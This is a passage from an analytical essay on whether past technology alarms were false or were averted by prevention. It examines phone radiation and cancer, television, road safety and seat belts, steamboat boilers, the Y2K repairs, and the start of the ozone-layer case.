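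The animal evidence, by contrast, suggests harm. Mevissen and colleagues (2025), also with some WHO funding, reviewed 52 studies in *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*. They judged with high certainty that exposure increased gliomas and a rare heart tumour in male rats. They cautioned that applying these findings to people is particularly complex, because nobody knows how the radiation might cause cancer or how to compare doses.

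Their judgement relied heavily on a large experiment by the US National Toxicology Program. Teams in Korea and Japan have since tried to reproduce its result by exposing rats to phone signals for more than 18 hours a day, from before birth until the age of two. The dose was 4 watts per kilogram of body weight, while Australia's limit for the general public is 0.08. Neither team found a significant increase in tumours. ARPANSA's *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the American result. Between 50 and 62 percent of the exposed male rats in that experiment survived to the end, compared with 28 percent of the unexposed ones, so the exposed rats had more time to develop tumours.

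The new experiments had weaknesses too. Microwave News' *Commentary on Japanese-Korean NTP Lite Project* (2026) quotes three critics who argue that using a single dose and small groups biased the studies toward finding nothing. Their objection to the group size is reasonable. Each team exposed 70 rats, and gliomas occur in 0 to 4 percent of unexposed rats. At a rate of 2 percent, a group of 70 would have one or two gliomas without exposure, and doubling the rate would add only one or two more. ARPANSA, the Australian radiation regulator, also accepts that groups of this size may miss a small increase in a rare cancer.

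The reassuring sources are also less independent than they may look. Ken Karipidis, the lead author of the human review, works for ARPANSA, and Elwood also took part in the review. Other scientists dispute the review. The research database EMF-Portal lists a 2025 critique by Frank and colleagues whose title alleges "serious flaws". The New Zealand cancer trend is valuable because it doesn't depend on which studies the reviewers chose or how they graded them.

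Under the rules of the 88-case review, mobile phones would probably still be in the "jury is still out" category, because expert panels have reached different conclusions about people and rats. But the alarm was about people, and the evidence that phones cause little or no brain cancer in adults is now strong. That evidence applies to phones that comply with exposure limits, so it does not show what would have happened without those limits. The evidence on other possible harms is much weaker. For example, Elwood and Karipidis report that the WHO reviews found no effect on human fertility in observational studies, but with low or very low confidence.

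An alarm can revive even when the evidence for the feared harm is weak. The American government became more worried about cell phones while the human evidence was becoming more reassuring. Scientific American's *RFK, Jr., shifts focus to questioning whether cell phones are safe* reported that the Food and Drug Administration had removed web pages describing phones as safe, and that its parent department planned new research. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had earlier represented people who sued telecom companies over brain tumours (Advisory Board, 2026). In September 2026 the department asked the public and experts for evidence on the health effects of electromagnetic fields (HHS, 2026).

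### Was television harmless?

People warned that television would make children violent, damage their schoolwork, or ruin public life. If a study rules out one of these harms, the others are still possible.

Parents who let small children watch a lot of television differ from other parents in many ways, so comparing heavy and light viewers can mislead. Economists have looked instead for places where television arrived at different times for reasons unrelated to the families living there. These differences in timing create a natural experiment, in which access to television varies much as it would if researchers had assigned it.

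Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tested how television affected American children's schoolwork in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (2008). Some cities got television in the 1940s and others only in the 1950s, partly because the government stopped issuing station licences between 1948 and 1952. In a city that got television late, older pupils had spent their preschool years without it, while younger pupils had grown up with it. Gentzkow and Shapiro compared these pupils' test scores in a large national survey from 1965, using cities that got television early to account for ordinary differences between age groups.

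Their best estimate was that each additional year of preschool television raised average scores by 0.02 standard deviations, or about a third of a point on an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. The true effect might have been zero or slightly negative, but the data ruled out a loss of more than about 0.03 standard deviations a year. Over four preschool years, that maximum loss would amount to less than two points on an IQ scale, so the alarm about this harm looks false for this period. The gains in reading and general knowledge were largest for children whose families did not mainly speak English at home, children whose mothers had not finished high school, and nonwhite children.

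The results were different for commercial cable television in Norway. In *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* (2019), Øystein Hernæs, Simen Markussen and Knut Røed studied the spread of cable, which brought commercial channels to some municipalities earlier than to others. Boys who grew up with more access to these channels had lower cognitive ability as young men and were less likely to finish high school. The researchers attribute this mainly to light entertainment.

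The Norwegian and American results are compatible. In the United States in the early 1950s, the alternative to television was no television. Norwegian families already had public television, and the study measured what happened when they gained commercial channels. A small child who hears little English at home may learn words from television, while an older boy may watch game shows instead of reading. The effect depends on the programmes and on what they replace, so neither study shows whether television in general is good or bad for the mind.

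*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), by Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei, is a study of whether television harmed politics. It compares Italian towns that received Silvio Berlusconi's private network, Mediaset, at different times. In the early 1980s, when some towns received it before others, the network broadcast entertainment and almost no news. In 1994, when Berlusconi first ran for office, his party's vote share was roughly one percentage point higher in the towns that had received Mediaset early. The effect lasted for five elections. It was strongest among people who had been very young or fairly old when the channels arrived, the groups that watched most. Those who had watched as children also showed lower cognitive skills and less civic engagement as adults.

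One percentage point is a small share of the vote, though it can decide a close election. A vote for Berlusconi is also not a harm in itself, since voters may prefer any party they like. The lower skills and weaker civic engagement are better evidence of harm. They also resemble what the American critic Neil Postman feared in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), that television would turn public life into entertainment. Someone who looked only at the American test scores would have missed this possibility.

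All this evidence came too late to be the reason the alarm about television faded. Gentzkow and Shapiro published their study 43 years after the pupils took the tests, when parents were already worrying about video games and the internet. The Norwegian and Italian studies appeared in 2019, after people had shifted their worry to smartphones, in the pattern Orben describes. Someone who declared television harmless in the 1990s because people had stopped worrying about it would have been roughly right about American preschoolers but probably wrong about Norwegian boys.

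## Adaptation: how engineering, law and norms reduce a real danger

Early nineteenth-century builders used lifts for freight but seldom for people, because ropes frayed and platforms fell. In 1854 the American mechanic Elisha Otis stood on a platform high above a crowd in New York and told an assistant to cut the rope. A spring-loaded catch he had designed gripped the guide rails, and the platform stopped after a few inches. Three years later a New York department store installed a passenger lift, but customers refused to use it and the store took it out. Hotel guests, who had luggage to carry, were more willing, and lifts slowly became ordinary. Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) tells this story as part of a wider argument about how law should respond to new machines.

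Lifts have become safer, so it is sensible to ride in them today even though people were right to avoid the first ones. When alarm about a technology fades because the danger has been reduced, the original alarm was correct.

Adaptation usually takes five steps:

1. The technology harms people.
2. Someone notices the harm.
3. Someone works out the cause.
4. Someone finds a remedy.
5. The remedy spreads to most of the people in danger.

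The last step can take much longer than the others. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, dates the first factory-fitted lap belts in American cars to 1956, when they were an optional extra. Millions of Americans began to wear seat belts only between 1984 and 1988, when states made it compulsory.

The remedies come in several kinds. Engineering changes the machine or its surroundings, as Otis's catch did. Regulation sets requirements that apply before any accident, while liability makes people pay for one afterwards, which gives them a reason to prevent it. Social norms work through approval and shame, for example when a host takes the car keys from a drunk guest. People also become more skilled with practice, as drivers do in their first years at the wheel. Most successful remedies combine several of these. Seat belts are engineering, but they protect people only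 if a law or habit gets them to buckle up. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American vehicle standards, estimates that seat belt use saved 404,000 lives between 1975 and 2019.

### A century of deaths on American roads

Motor vehicles killed 36 people in the United States in 1900 and 12,155 in 1920. The figures below through 2024 come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), which also estimates how far Americans drove each year. The 2025 figure comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

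| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 12,155 | 25.54 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 15.12 |
| 1940 | 32,914 | 10.89 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 7.24 |
| 1960 | 36,399 | 5.06 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 3.35 |
| 1990 | 44,599 | 2.08 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.53 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |

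The improvement has continued into 2026. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates that 16,750 people died in traffic crashes in the first half of the year, or 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles traveled, down from 1.05 in the first half of 2025.

Driving a mile in the United States is now about 96 percent less deadly than it was in 1920. But Americans drive about 70 times as far, so three times as many of them die on the roads. At the 1920 rate, the traffic of 2024 would have killed about 840,000 people, though few people would drive so much if it were that dangerous. Adaptation explains the lower risk per mile, but people accept the remaining deaths because of habituation.

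The gains can also reverse. Between 1961 and 1966 the rate rose from 4.92 to 5.50, and annual deaths rose 40 percent. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for all new cars. The first standards took effect in 1968.

By 1965, before that law, the rate had fallen to 5.30. That drop was 83 percent of the total fall in deaths per mile between 1920 and 2025. In proportional terms, the rate fell by 79 percent both from 1920 to 1965 and from 1965 to 2025, but the first fall took 45 years and the second took 60.

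Trends from before the law can't settle whether it did harm or good, because the apparent effect depends on the starting year. If the rate had kept falling at its average pace for 1920–1965, it would have reached about 0.65 by 2025, well below the actual 1.10, and an opponent of regulation could cite that gap as evidence of harm. But the decline had slowed before Congress acted, and extending the 1950–1965 trend gives about 1.5, well above the actual rate.

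Before 1966, states already licensed drivers and set speed limits, and cities put up traffic lights. Manufacturers also introduced four-wheel brakes and safety glass. The early decline is therefore good evidence that people can make a technology safer without a national law about its design, but much weaker evidence that they can do so without any law.

### Counting the lives that safer vehicles saved

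Kahane, who worked for NHTSA, tried to isolate the effect of vehicle technology. The agency had compared deaths in models built just before and just after they received a new safety feature. Kahane combined the results to estimate how many more people would have died in vehicles without these features.

Kahane gives an example with 1,000 drivers who die in head-on collisions in cars built to 1960 standards. Energy-absorbing steering columns cut such deaths by 12.1 percent, so 879 of the drivers would still have died with them. Modern seat belts would have cut the remaining deaths by 42 percent, to 510, and air bags would have cut those by 25.3 percent, to 381. Together, the three features would have saved 619 of the drivers. In practice, Kahane worked backwards from the deaths that actually occurred, checking which features each vehicle had and calculating how many people would have died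 without them.

By this method, vehicle safety technology saved 115 lives in 1960, 27,621 in 2012 and 613,501 in total from 1960 through 2012. Over that period, the risk of death per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 percent. Safer vehicles alone would have cut the risk to 44 percent of its 1960 level, and all other factors alone would have cut it to 43 percent. Multiplying these two figures gives the combined result, 19 percent of the 1960 level.

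Kahane found that vehicle technology had reduced the risk of death by less than 10 percent as late as 1975, because many older cars were still on the road. Most of the fall in risk between 1965 and 1975 had other causes, including new interstate highways. Deaths dropped by 16 percent in 1974, when an energy crisis and a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour led people to drive less and more slowly. The big gains from vehicle technology came after 1984, beginning with laws requiring seat belt use.

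Some of "everything else" was not adaptation. The large generation born after the Second World War grew out of its most dangerous driving years. More women drove, and women have fewer fatal crashes. People moved from the countryside to metropolitan areas, where a mile of driving is less deadly. These changes saved lives, but nobody made them in response to the danger of cars, so part of the decline was luck rather than evidence of society's ability to adapt.

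The newest federal estimate is larger. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019 alone. It estimates the total benefit at $17.3 trillion and the cost at roughly $1 trillion. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, attribute $10.9 trillion of that benefit to the federal requirements and $6.4 trillion to equipment that manufacturers installed voluntarily. If the lives saved divide in the same proportion, the rules saved about 540,000 people and manufacturers' own choices about 320,000. This split is uncertain because manufacturers may install equipment voluntarily when they expect a rule or fear a lawsuit.

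### Peltzman's objection

All these estimates assume that people drive the same way in a safer car. The economist Sam Peltzman challenged that assumption in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), arguing that drivers balance safety against other things they want, such as arriving sooner. If a belt makes a crash less likely to kill them, they can drive faster at no greater risk to themselves. Suppose belts halve the chance that a crash kills the driver, and drivers speed up enough to crash twice as often. Just as many drivers would die, and pedestrians would be in more danger.

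Engineering studies at the time implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the required safety devices. Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to estimate how the death rate depended on factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers. He then predicted what the rate would have been after 1965 without regulation. The actual rate was about as high as he predicted, so he concluded that changes in driving had cancelled out virtually all of the benefit. His figures over time also suggested that fewer people were dying inside cars and more outside them.

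Kahane's results suggest another reason why Peltzman found so little effect. Peltzman's data ended in 1972, and if vehicle technology had reduced the risk by less than 10 percent even in 1975, deaths without it would have been at most about 11 percent higher. That is roughly half the effect Peltzman was looking for, and it is hard to detect while a very large generation of teenagers is learning to drive.

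Later researchers had more years of data. In 1984 the economists Robert Crandall and John Graham found that the safety gains from engineering far outweighed any effect of changes in driving. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states that introduced seat belt laws at different times. This is a stronger test because states without a new law show what else was changing. They found that belt use reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. But the benefit was considerably smaller than NHTSA had estimated, so the federal totals may be too high even if Peltzman was wrong about the reason.

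Kahane's figures also allow a rough check on whether drivers cancelled the gains from safer vehicles by taking more risks. Between 1983 and 2012, better vehicles and greater belt use cut his index of vehicle risk from 87 to 44. If drivers had cancelled the whole gain, the index for everything else would have had to double, from 51 to about 101, but it fell to 43. Better roads, better medicine and less drunk driving could have hidden the change in behaviour, as a defender of Peltzman might argue, but to hide a complete offset they would have had to cut the risk by well over half in those 29 years. Studies of professional racing have found that drivers take more risks in safer cars, so some offset is quite possible, but a complete offset on ordinary roads is very hard to believe.

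### Steamboat boilers

American steamboats are an older test case, in which two laws targeted the same danger. Their high-pressure boilers sometimes burst, scalding passengers or throwing them into the river. According to a federal count, 233 explosions killed more than 2,500 people between 1816 and 1848.

The causes of boiler explosions were known for most of that time. In 1830 the federal government began paying for experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia. Its researchers blamed ordinary faults, such as excessive pressure, low water, poor materials and careless crews, and rejected a popular theory that water in the boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. In 1836 they recommended regular pressure tests and drafted a law.

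Congress passed a much weaker law in 1838. Owners had to have their boilers inspected every six months, but the law did not specify what tests an inspector should perform or what a boiler had to withstand. The law also made it easier to sue, because courts had to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could prove otherwise.

The explosions continued. According to the historian John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), about 70 explosions killed some 625 people between 1841 and 1848, and about 50 more killed over 1,100 between 1848 and 1852. Congress then passed a second law, which set a maximum boiler pressure, required inspectors to test passenger boats' boilers every year at one and a half times their working pressure, and required engineers and pilots to have a licence. Burke reports that about 20 explosions killed some 220 people from 1854 to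 1858.

Deaths had fallen by about four-fifths compared with the years just before the law. That comparison favors the law, because Congress acted after an unusually bad period and deaths might have fallen anyway. Compared with the 1840s, annual deaths fell by about two-fifths. A single explosion could also change the totals. In 1865, thirteen years after the stronger law, the boilers of the *Sultana*, a steamboat overloaded with soldiers returning from the Civil War, blew up and killed more than 1,100 people. Unlike the road figures, these counts also don't account for how many people travelled.

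Still, the evidence favours the second law, because explosions themselves became less frequent and the law required what the engineers had recommended. The failure after 1838 is just as informative, because people had noticed the harm, identified the cause and found a remedy by 1836, but nobody enforced the remedy for another sixteen years.

### Adapting without new statutes

The 1852 law applied to one technology. Dickinson argues that lawmakers rarely need such laws, because general law already covers most of the harm a new machine can do. Someone who carelessly injures another person must pay damages, whether the cause is a badly stacked pile of hay or a lift. When lifts appeared, American courts required owners to use sound materials and take reasonable care. Owners could not escape liability simply by showing that everyone else in the trade did the same as they had.

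Dickinson applies the same reasoning to newer machines. A company can already be liable for a false and damaging statement that nobody in particular wrote. In one case, a telephone directory misprinted a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". In his view, a company whose AI chatbot accuses a real person of an invented crime can also be liable if it designed the chatbot badly or kept publishing the claim after learning it was false. Courts can likewise treat a crash caused by a self-driving car's faulty design like one caused by any other defective product.

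Special statutes also have drawbacks. Legislators can't predict how a technology will develop. Established companies may shape the rules to keep out competitors, and agencies find old rules hard to update. Some early lift laws look foolish. New York barred women from operating lifts before seven in the morning, and many states would not let anyone under 18 operate one that went faster than about two miles an hour. Dickinson concedes that new technology often calls for some legal innovation, but he thinks this usually means working out how existing principles apply.

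Dickinson's argument is a useful reminder that the law still applies when no new statutes are passed. But the history of lifts supports his argument less well than he suggests. Some of the special statutes required safety catches and automatic doors, and he gives no accident figures that would separate their effect from the effects of the courts or better engineering.

General law can also be slow to adapt. In 1895 a Wisconsin court rejected a claim against a lift manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with the company. New York's highest court broke with that rule for carmakers in 1916, in a case about a collapsed wooden wheel. Judges adapted the law without a statute, but people injured in the meantime often had no claim against the manufacturer.

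Steamboats and seat belts are harder cases for the argument that liability makes technology safer. An 1838 US law gave injured steamboat passengers a stronger claim than ordinary negligence law did, but boilers kept exploding until inspectors had real tests to apply. An unbelted driver mostly endangers himself, so there is often nobody else to sue. Cars had seat belts for years before state laws got people to wear them.

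### What trial and error requires

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the best-known general defence of learning from accidents in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to the demand that people prove a technology safe before they try it, which he called "trial without error". Often we can learn what a technology does only by using it, so requiring proof first can prevent us from ever getting that proof. Caution also prevents some experiments that would have reduced dangers already killing people. For example, a city that had banned lifts until someone proved them safe would have left its residents exposed to falls on the stairs.

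Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, preventing a danger before it appears, from resilience, the ability to cope with dangers nobody foresaw. He thought anticipation made sense when people could predict a danger with confidence, but that they seldom could.

His critics replied that people can learn from only some kinds of error. The philosopher Robert Goodin had argued in 1980 that nuclear power was unsuited to this approach because errors might be enormous and some of the damage might appear too late to correct the policy. The five steps of adaptation show where such problems arise.

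To adapt after an error, enough people must survive it with the resources to respond. A car crash or a burst boiler is terrible for its victims, but it leaves the rest of society able to investigate. The error must also be visible. Everyone on the riverbank knew when a steamboat's boiler exploded, whereas a technology that raised the rate of a common disease by a few percent could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed.

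Someone must also be able to trace the harm to its cause. The Franklin Institute could heat boilers until they burst, and American investigators have recorded every fatal road crash since 1975. Dickinson's general law depends heavily on this condition, because a court can't make a company pay until the injured person connects the injury to something the company did.

Finally, the harm must grow slowly enough for the remedy to catch up. Suppose a technology kills 100 people in its first year and the remedy takes 15 years to spread. By then the technology is killing about 280 people a year if annual deaths double every ten years, but more than three million if they double every year. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* makes a similar point about the Industrial Revolution. The spindle, one of its typical machines, took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, which gave society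 and its rules time to adapt.

Cars did not always meet this last condition comfortably. Between 1900 and 1920, American road deaths doubled roughly every two and a half years. If they had kept rising at that rate, no programme of road building or driver training could have kept up. The rise slowed partly because each mile of driving became safer and partly because driving could not keep growing so fast once millions of families had a car.

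Adaptation is possible but not certain even when a danger meets all four conditions, as the experience of steamboat passengers between 1836 and 1852 shows. When a danger fails one of the conditions, people may still be able to reduce it, but they have to act on a prediction. The prediction may be wrong, which is the difficulty Wildavsky described. President Ford, for example, ordered vaccinations against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

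## False alarm or successful prevention: the problem of the missing comparison

Most Americans never had the swine flu vaccine in 1976, and no epidemic came. That is the only reason we know the alarm was false. If President Ford's programme had reached everybody, there would still have been no epidemic, and many people would have credited the vaccine.

In the opposite and more familiar mistake, known as the *preparedness paradox*, people prevent a disaster, see little damage and conclude that the danger was never serious. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) gives the example of the captain of the *Titanic*, whom people blame for hitting the iceberg but would hardly have thanked for missing it. Similarly, according to research on PreventionWeb, people who escape a hazard unharmed can come to see it as less threatening, unless something about the escape shows how close they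 came to harm.

Both mistakes arise because part of the evidence is missing:

| | People take precautions that work | Nobody takes precautions |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is slight | Little harm | Little harm |
| The danger is real | Little harm | Serious harm |

Only the outcomes of people who took no precautions show whether the danger was real. When everyone takes precautions, there is no such group, and we would see little harm whether the technology was harmless or people had adapted to it.

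Precautions sometimes fail, though, so the absence of harm is some evidence that a danger was slight. It is good evidence only if we had reason to think the precautions would fail. Suppose an observer initially thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or slight, and expects the precautions to stop a real danger nine times in ten. If no harm follows, the observer's confidence that the danger was slight should rise from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If the observer had expected the precautions to work just one time in five, it should rise to 83 percent.

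The philosopher Hans Jonas drew a moral conclusion from the paradox in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). People prophesy doom in order to prevent it, he argued, so it would be very unjust to mock them later when things turn out less badly: "To have been wrong may have been their merit." Dupuy, in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, explains that someone who gives such a warning is predicting only what would happen without prevention. Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, compares this with Bison Futé, a French service that forecasts traffic jams so that drivers will change their plans. If enough of them do, the road stays clear, but that doesn't mean the forecast was a mistake.

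Jonas was right that the absence of a disaster does not refute a warning, but it does not confirm the warning either, and he wrote only that being wrong "may" have been a merit. Someone who warned of an imaginary danger could use the same defence, as long as people had acted on the warning.

### The year 2000 problem

In the 1960s, programmers saved expensive storage space by writing years with two digits, so that 1965 became 65. They kept doing this even after storage became cheaper. In 1999, a program working out the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 99 and get 39. In 2000, it would subtract 60 from 00 and get minus 60. Programs that sorted records by date would put 2000 before 1999, and programs that checked expiry dates would reject cards, medicines and food that were still good.

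Martyn Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) describes some early signs of the Y2K problem, or millennium bug. In 1992, a 104-year-old American was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because a computer had subtracted her birth year, 88, from 92. Some programmers had also forgotten that 2000 was a leap year, and some personal computers would reset their clocks to 1980.

Programmers could repair the main fault in two ways. They could expand every year to four digits, which meant changing the stored data and every program that used it. Or they could keep two digits and add a rule, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. The rule was cheaper but would stop working once dates fell outside the range it covered.

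Unlike earlier computer faults, the Y2K bug might make many unrelated systems fail at the same time. People feared power cuts, grounded aircraft and lost bank records. The greatest uncertainty concerned embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, factory machinery and other equipment. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide, though Thomas warns that the evidence for this estimate is poor.

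Little happened when 1 January 2000 came. The power stayed on and banks kept their records, but ticket machines jammed on some Australian buses, and a video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a film that appeared to be a hundred years overdue. Thomas also lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States.

### Quiggin's evidence that the danger was small

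The Australian economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. He had been a public sceptic before 1 January 2000. He accepted that a few critical systems needed repair in advance, but thought most organisations should have waited to see what broke and then repaired it, a policy known as "fix on failure". To support this, he looked for people who had taken few precautions.

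Italy was Quiggin's main example. The country's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November, a British organisation called Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no serious trouble. Officials later suggested that less prepared countries had escaped because they used less technology. Quiggin answered that this may be true of very poor countries but is absurd for Italy, and that countries with many old computers should have suffered most.

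His next example was small businesses. The United States had more than 23 million, and surveys showed that many were not ready, yet few reported failures. The president's Y2K council explained that firms tend not to report problems they fix quickly. Over 70 percent of surveyed companies had Y2K glitches before the new year, and the public noticed almost none of them. Quiggin points out that the council's explanation implies that fix on failure had worked.

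Quiggin also used evidence from 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year, some of them badly prepared. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of all Y2K failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, so Quiggin argued that the best estimate of critical failures for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

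This argument is good evidence against a general collapse but weaker against a handful of serious failures. If we should have expected three critical failures in 1999, and they were independent, there was about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. Gartner's ratio would then imply five or six in 2000. Many organisations had also made repairs by 1999, so the quiet of that year, like the quiet of January 2000, could mean either that the problem was minor or that the repairs worked.

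The best support for Quiggin comes from a survey made before anyone knew the outcome. In *The Millennium Bug* (1999), the computer scientist Ross Anderson examined the systems of Cambridge University, whose 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges resemble a varied group of small and medium-sized businesses. They run hotels and laboratories, treat patients and operate aircraft. Most of their systems were fine, and many of the faulty ones only needed the date reset, though some equipment needed new software or replacement. None of the faults found by then would have seriously affected the university's work, even if ignored until January 2000. Anderson concluded that the average small business owner, who was doing nothing about the bug, was behaving rationally.

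### Thomas's evidence that repairs prevented failures

Thomas had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K services, so he had a professional interest in the repairs, just as Quiggin had a public position to defend. His strongest evidence comes from tests in which engineers set an unrepaired system's clock forward and saw how it behaved, which nobody could learn by watching a repaired system in January 2000.

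In 1997, the carmaker Chrysler turned the clocks in one of its plants to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, so no one could get in or out, and the clocks that recorded working hours stopped working. A Swedish nuclear operator ran a similar test in 1998, and the computers shut the reactor down. The British Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. Visa found that a tenth of its card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999 and asked banks to stop issuing such cards until the machines worked.

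A test can prove that a fault exists without showing how much damage it would have done. As Quiggin notes, engineers often design critical equipment to go into its safest state when something fails. The Swedish reactor's shutdown would have meant lost electricity, but it is not evidence that a nuclear accident was coming. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates. Only 4 percent of those, about three controllers, had a year 2000 problem. Faults were rare, but one that left food undercooked would have forced Kraft to stop a production line.

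Thomas also challenges the comparison with countries and companies that started late. He argues that they benefited from work others had already done. Suppliers had corrected their products, and programmers had developed tools that found and repaired two-digit dates automatically. In 1996, a repair cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998, but it fell to a few cents.

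Italy had not ignored the problem either. Thomas quotes estimates that it spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999, about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Umpleby reports in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* that when Italy's coordinator began checking with important utilities, they told him they had already fixed the problem. Multinational companies had apparently been working with them without telling the government. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that worried experts most, which ran power grids, pipelines and chemical plants. A correction by one manufacturer could therefore protect customers in many countries.

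Quiggin had answered an earlier version of this argument in 2005. Officials had claimed that engineers had to check huge numbers of individual devices to avert the danger. If that was true, he argued, Italy could not have escaped by borrowing information from the United States. And if borrowing worked, Australia should have done the same and saved much of the estimated A$12 billion it spent.

The part about Australia is hard to dispute. Even if the American repairs were necessary, a country that could wait for cheaper tools had a good reason to do so, at least for systems that were quick to repair. But someone had to develop the tools, so not every country could have followed Italy's example. Quiggin's point about individual devices is evidence against the claim that every device needed checking, but not against the claim that a few types were dangerous and their manufacturers could identify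 them. Umpleby reports that early starters published what they had learned, which let late starters look for only the vulnerable equipment.

### Which systems each side was right about

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In *Y2K*, a post written 25 years after the event, Quiggin repeats that he had always made an exception for critical systems that depended on exact timing. Thomas accepts that consultants and suppliers exaggerated the threat, and that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had no clock.

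Fix on failure is a sensible policy when people can see the failure, manage without the system for a while and repair it quickly. A small shop whose invoicing program breaks can write invoices by hand. Quiggin is probably right about most small businesses, ordinary office computers and the microwave ovens that some organisations checked. He is probably right about most embedded devices too. A brief power cut would have reset the date in many of them, so any that depended on the date would have failed long before 2000.

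A large bank could not have waited for its software to fail before fixing it, because its customers could not have waited for the repairs. Anderson describes one that installed new accounting software in the late 1980s, although Anderson's manager had warned that its two-digit dates would begin to fail in 1999. The 180-day deposits would go wrong first, then the 90-day deposits and finally the ordinary accounts. The bank had changed the software in thousands of small ways, so it could not just install a corrected version, and it eventually spent a fortune on repairs. Thomas is probably right about banks, card networks, large payrolls and industrial control systems.

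He is also right about systems that fail without anyone noticing. From January 2000, a computer program used in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and therefore their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some with high-risk pregnancies were told they needed no further tests. The hospitals learned of the fault only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the syndrome, which was too late to fix the harm.

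An accident at the end of 1996 supports part of each side's case. The control software at an aluminium plant subtracted the number of days already counted from 366. On the last day of that leap year the result was zero, which the software could not process, so the system shut down and equipment was damaged. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its operators heard what had happened and took manual control in time. The damage at the first plant counts against Quiggin's suggestion that date errors in earlier leap years had all been too minor to report. But the response in Tasmania shows that a warning and a few minutes of work could sometimes replace an expensive repair.

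This evidence doesn't show what share of the money was wasted. Communications of the ACM's *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice* guesses that 99 percent of the repair money was well spent, while Quiggin thinks most of it was not. Neither estimate rests on a proper evaluation. Australia's official report on its programme was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. There may also have been more failures abroad than the comparison with Italy suggests. Senator Bob Bennett, who led the US Senate's Y2K committee, said that many people overseas had been too embarrassed to report failures, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Many small faults could have gone unreported for this reason, although a national power cut would have been noticed anyway.

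Robin Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, compares the spending to fire insurance, which nobody regrets buying just because the house did not burn down. Guenier ran Taskforce 2000, the organisation that had warned travellers about Italy. The comparison shows that the spending could have been reasonable before the outcome was known, but not that the price was right or the risk large. Guenier also concedes that large computer projects are usually late and incomplete, so it is hard to believe that every organisation repaired everything important in time. This supports Quiggin, because if the danger had been as great as people feared, the remaining faults should have caused more trouble.

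The lack of a comparison can also encourage wasteful prevention. Quiggin observes that managers who recommended fixing systems only after they failed risked blame for any breakdown and, in some countries, a lawsuit. Recommending checks on everything carried very little risk, because if nothing went wrong, managers could credit the checks. Such managers have reason to buy too much prevention, even though the preparedness paradox predicts that people will undervalue good prevention.

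### The ozone layer

Marginal Revolution mentions a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone and skin cancer as another exaggerated prediction of a disaster that never came. Here, too, nearly everyone took the same precaution, and no part of the world had a separate ozone layer to serve as a comparison. But scientists understood how the damage occurred well enough to calculate what would have happened without a response.

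Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them safe to handle but also let them last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer is. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that ultraviolet light would break the molecules apart there and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone in two steps:

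Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

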